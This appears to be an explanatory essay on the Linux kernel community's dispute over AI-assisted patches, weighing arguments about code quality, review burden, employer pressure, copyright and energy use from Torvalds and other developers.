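This matters most in concurrent code. If two threads each carry out ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. A test exercises only the orders that occur on the machine running it, so a fault that needs one rare order can go undetected through millions of runs. The page-cache patches that Torvalds submitted in October contained a race condition that neither he nor Claude Code had caught, which supports the objection. Reviewers found it before the code reached users, so the case also supports his trust in the normal process.

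Bugs in human-written code also support Torvalds's view that subtle mistakes are not new. One of the fixes in 7.2-rc7 was for a race in memory management that could make the kernel use memory it had already freed. The race had been in the kernel for eight years, since before coding agents existed, and human authors and reviewers had all missed it.

The useful comparison would be between the rates of serious faults in AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty. Nobody can calculate those rates reliably because too many developers leave the tag off AI-written changes.

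In an April 2026 email, Stoakes praised AI for finding bugs and analysing crashes but called the code it writes "god-awful". He didn't expect this to change, because he thought a model trained on everything could produce only the average of everything. That reasoning is weak, because developers can train a model on whether its code works, and an agent can discard failed attempts and keep one that succeeds. His experience with the patches he receives is better evidence, although it reflects the people who send them as much as the tools.

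### What an expert's success proves

Torvalds's October patches did not settle the argument. Tom's Hardware reported on 16 October that the kernel's pro-AI and anti-AI camps were still bickering. One immediate question was the plan to drop the Assisted-by tag. Outside the kernel, the computer maker System76 had just banned AI-generated content from COSMIC, its desktop software, according to Slashdot's excerpt from ZDNet.

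The patches are evidence that AI can do useful kernel work under expert direction. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when people without Torvalds's knowledge of the page cache use the same tool. Wilcox's 2025 comment was about such users, the "army of people" who use a tool without understanding its limits or their own, and then send the results to an overloaded maintainer.

Torvalds's guitar pedal example from Prague fits this objection. His first prompt for a new interface produced something "horrendous". He got further after pointing the AI to the version he had already written in C, which was ugly but worked the right way. A beginner would not have had such a version to show the AI, and might not have known what was wrong with the first result.

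His defence of vibe coding mostly avoids the problem, because a beginner's own project can fail without hurting anyone. The problem arises if the "gateway drug" works and the beginner moves on to the kernel. The rules can make that person promise to review a patch, and they may sincerely mean it, but signing the patch makes them responsible for it without giving them the skill to see that it is wrong.

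When Sasha Levin proposed adding configuration files for coding assistants to the kernel in 2025, Vlastimil Babka worried that developers would assume the files took care of everything, LWN reported. He and Stoakes both wanted a policy for people before the files were added.

Maintainers have always received poor patches from beginners, some of whom became good developers. Torvalds can fairly say that maintainers should do what they did before: reject bad work and help people who learn from the comments. But this takes more time when there are more patches, and a reviewer may be trying to teach someone who only pastes the comments back into the AI.

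Some contributors also don't choose their tools freely. Corbet shared kernel developer Lyude Paul's argument that for people who need their jobs, rules stricter than "a person needs to own the code" may be the only protection against an employer who pushes AI. It is safer for an engineer to tell a manager that the kernel's rules forbid something than to say that it seems unwise. A participant in the same conversation said this concern was part of why QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, first adopted a no-AI policy, which it is now reconsidering.

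Torvalds's promise that the project forces nobody to use AI doesn't help an engineer whose employer requires it. Paul's argument for a special rule is one of the better ones, because it would hold even if AI-written code were as good as human code.

### Legal and ethical reasons to refuse

Ellie, who contributes to other open-source projects but not to the kernel, argued against generated code in a May letter to the mailing list, *Concerns about AI code in the kernel* (2026). Ellie wrote that a model may reproduce somebody's code without the credit or licence that came with it, and cited a study that found at least 2–5% plagiarism in text from language models, even without prompts designed to cause it. That figure doesn't measure how often this happens in kernel patches. Ellie had few concerns about using AI to find bugs, since a bug report adds no code to Linux.

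Ts'o made a similar distinction in April. In his view, the project can safely ignore copyright when an AI reviews code, but not when someone pastes AI-written text into the kernel's documentation. He pointed out that researchers had extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary requests are much less likely to produce this kind of copying, but the result shows that a model can store long passages of its training text.

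A common objection to a ban is that nobody could enforce it. Ellie answered that kernel developers can't reliably detect code copied by hand from a proprietary program either, but they still forbid it, and the ban at least puts the blame on the person who broke it. This is a fair answer, although someone who copies code by hand knows they are doing it, while someone using an AI tool may not know that its output is copied.

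Ts'o objected to blanket bans for another reason. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), he notes that developers were using neural networks by 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into long-term kernels, so banning all code that AI tools had ever helped to build would mean going back to the kernel in Debian 8, released in 2015. That is a good argument against a careless definition of AI, but it doesn't defend generated code, because those networks only selected patches that people had written.

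DeVault, a free-software developer, objects to AI in Linux even when it produces good code. He argues that data centres use energy and water, that demand from AI companies raises the price of the hardware people need to run Linux, and that the project lends those companies some of its reputation by using their products. Torvalds answered that the kernel is "about the technology" and not a "social warrior" project.

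DeVault calls this hypocritical, because the choice of the GPL, which makes companies share their changes, was political as well as technical. DeVault also dismisses the invitation to fork Linux, since no group of objectors could maintain a project that large on its own. Torvalds's argument is weak here, because although anyone can fork the kernel in principle, a developer who wants their work to reach most Linux users has to deal with his version.

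That doesn't mean the kernel should refuse AI. Its AI patch reviews can account for only a tiny part of the industry's energy use, and giving them up would leave some security bugs unfixed on a great many machines. The point about reputation is harder to dismiss, because AI companies can advertise that Linux developers use their models, however little electricity the reviews use. Torvalds can decide that better software matters more, but he can't reach that decision by calling AI a tool, because it is an ethical judgement too.
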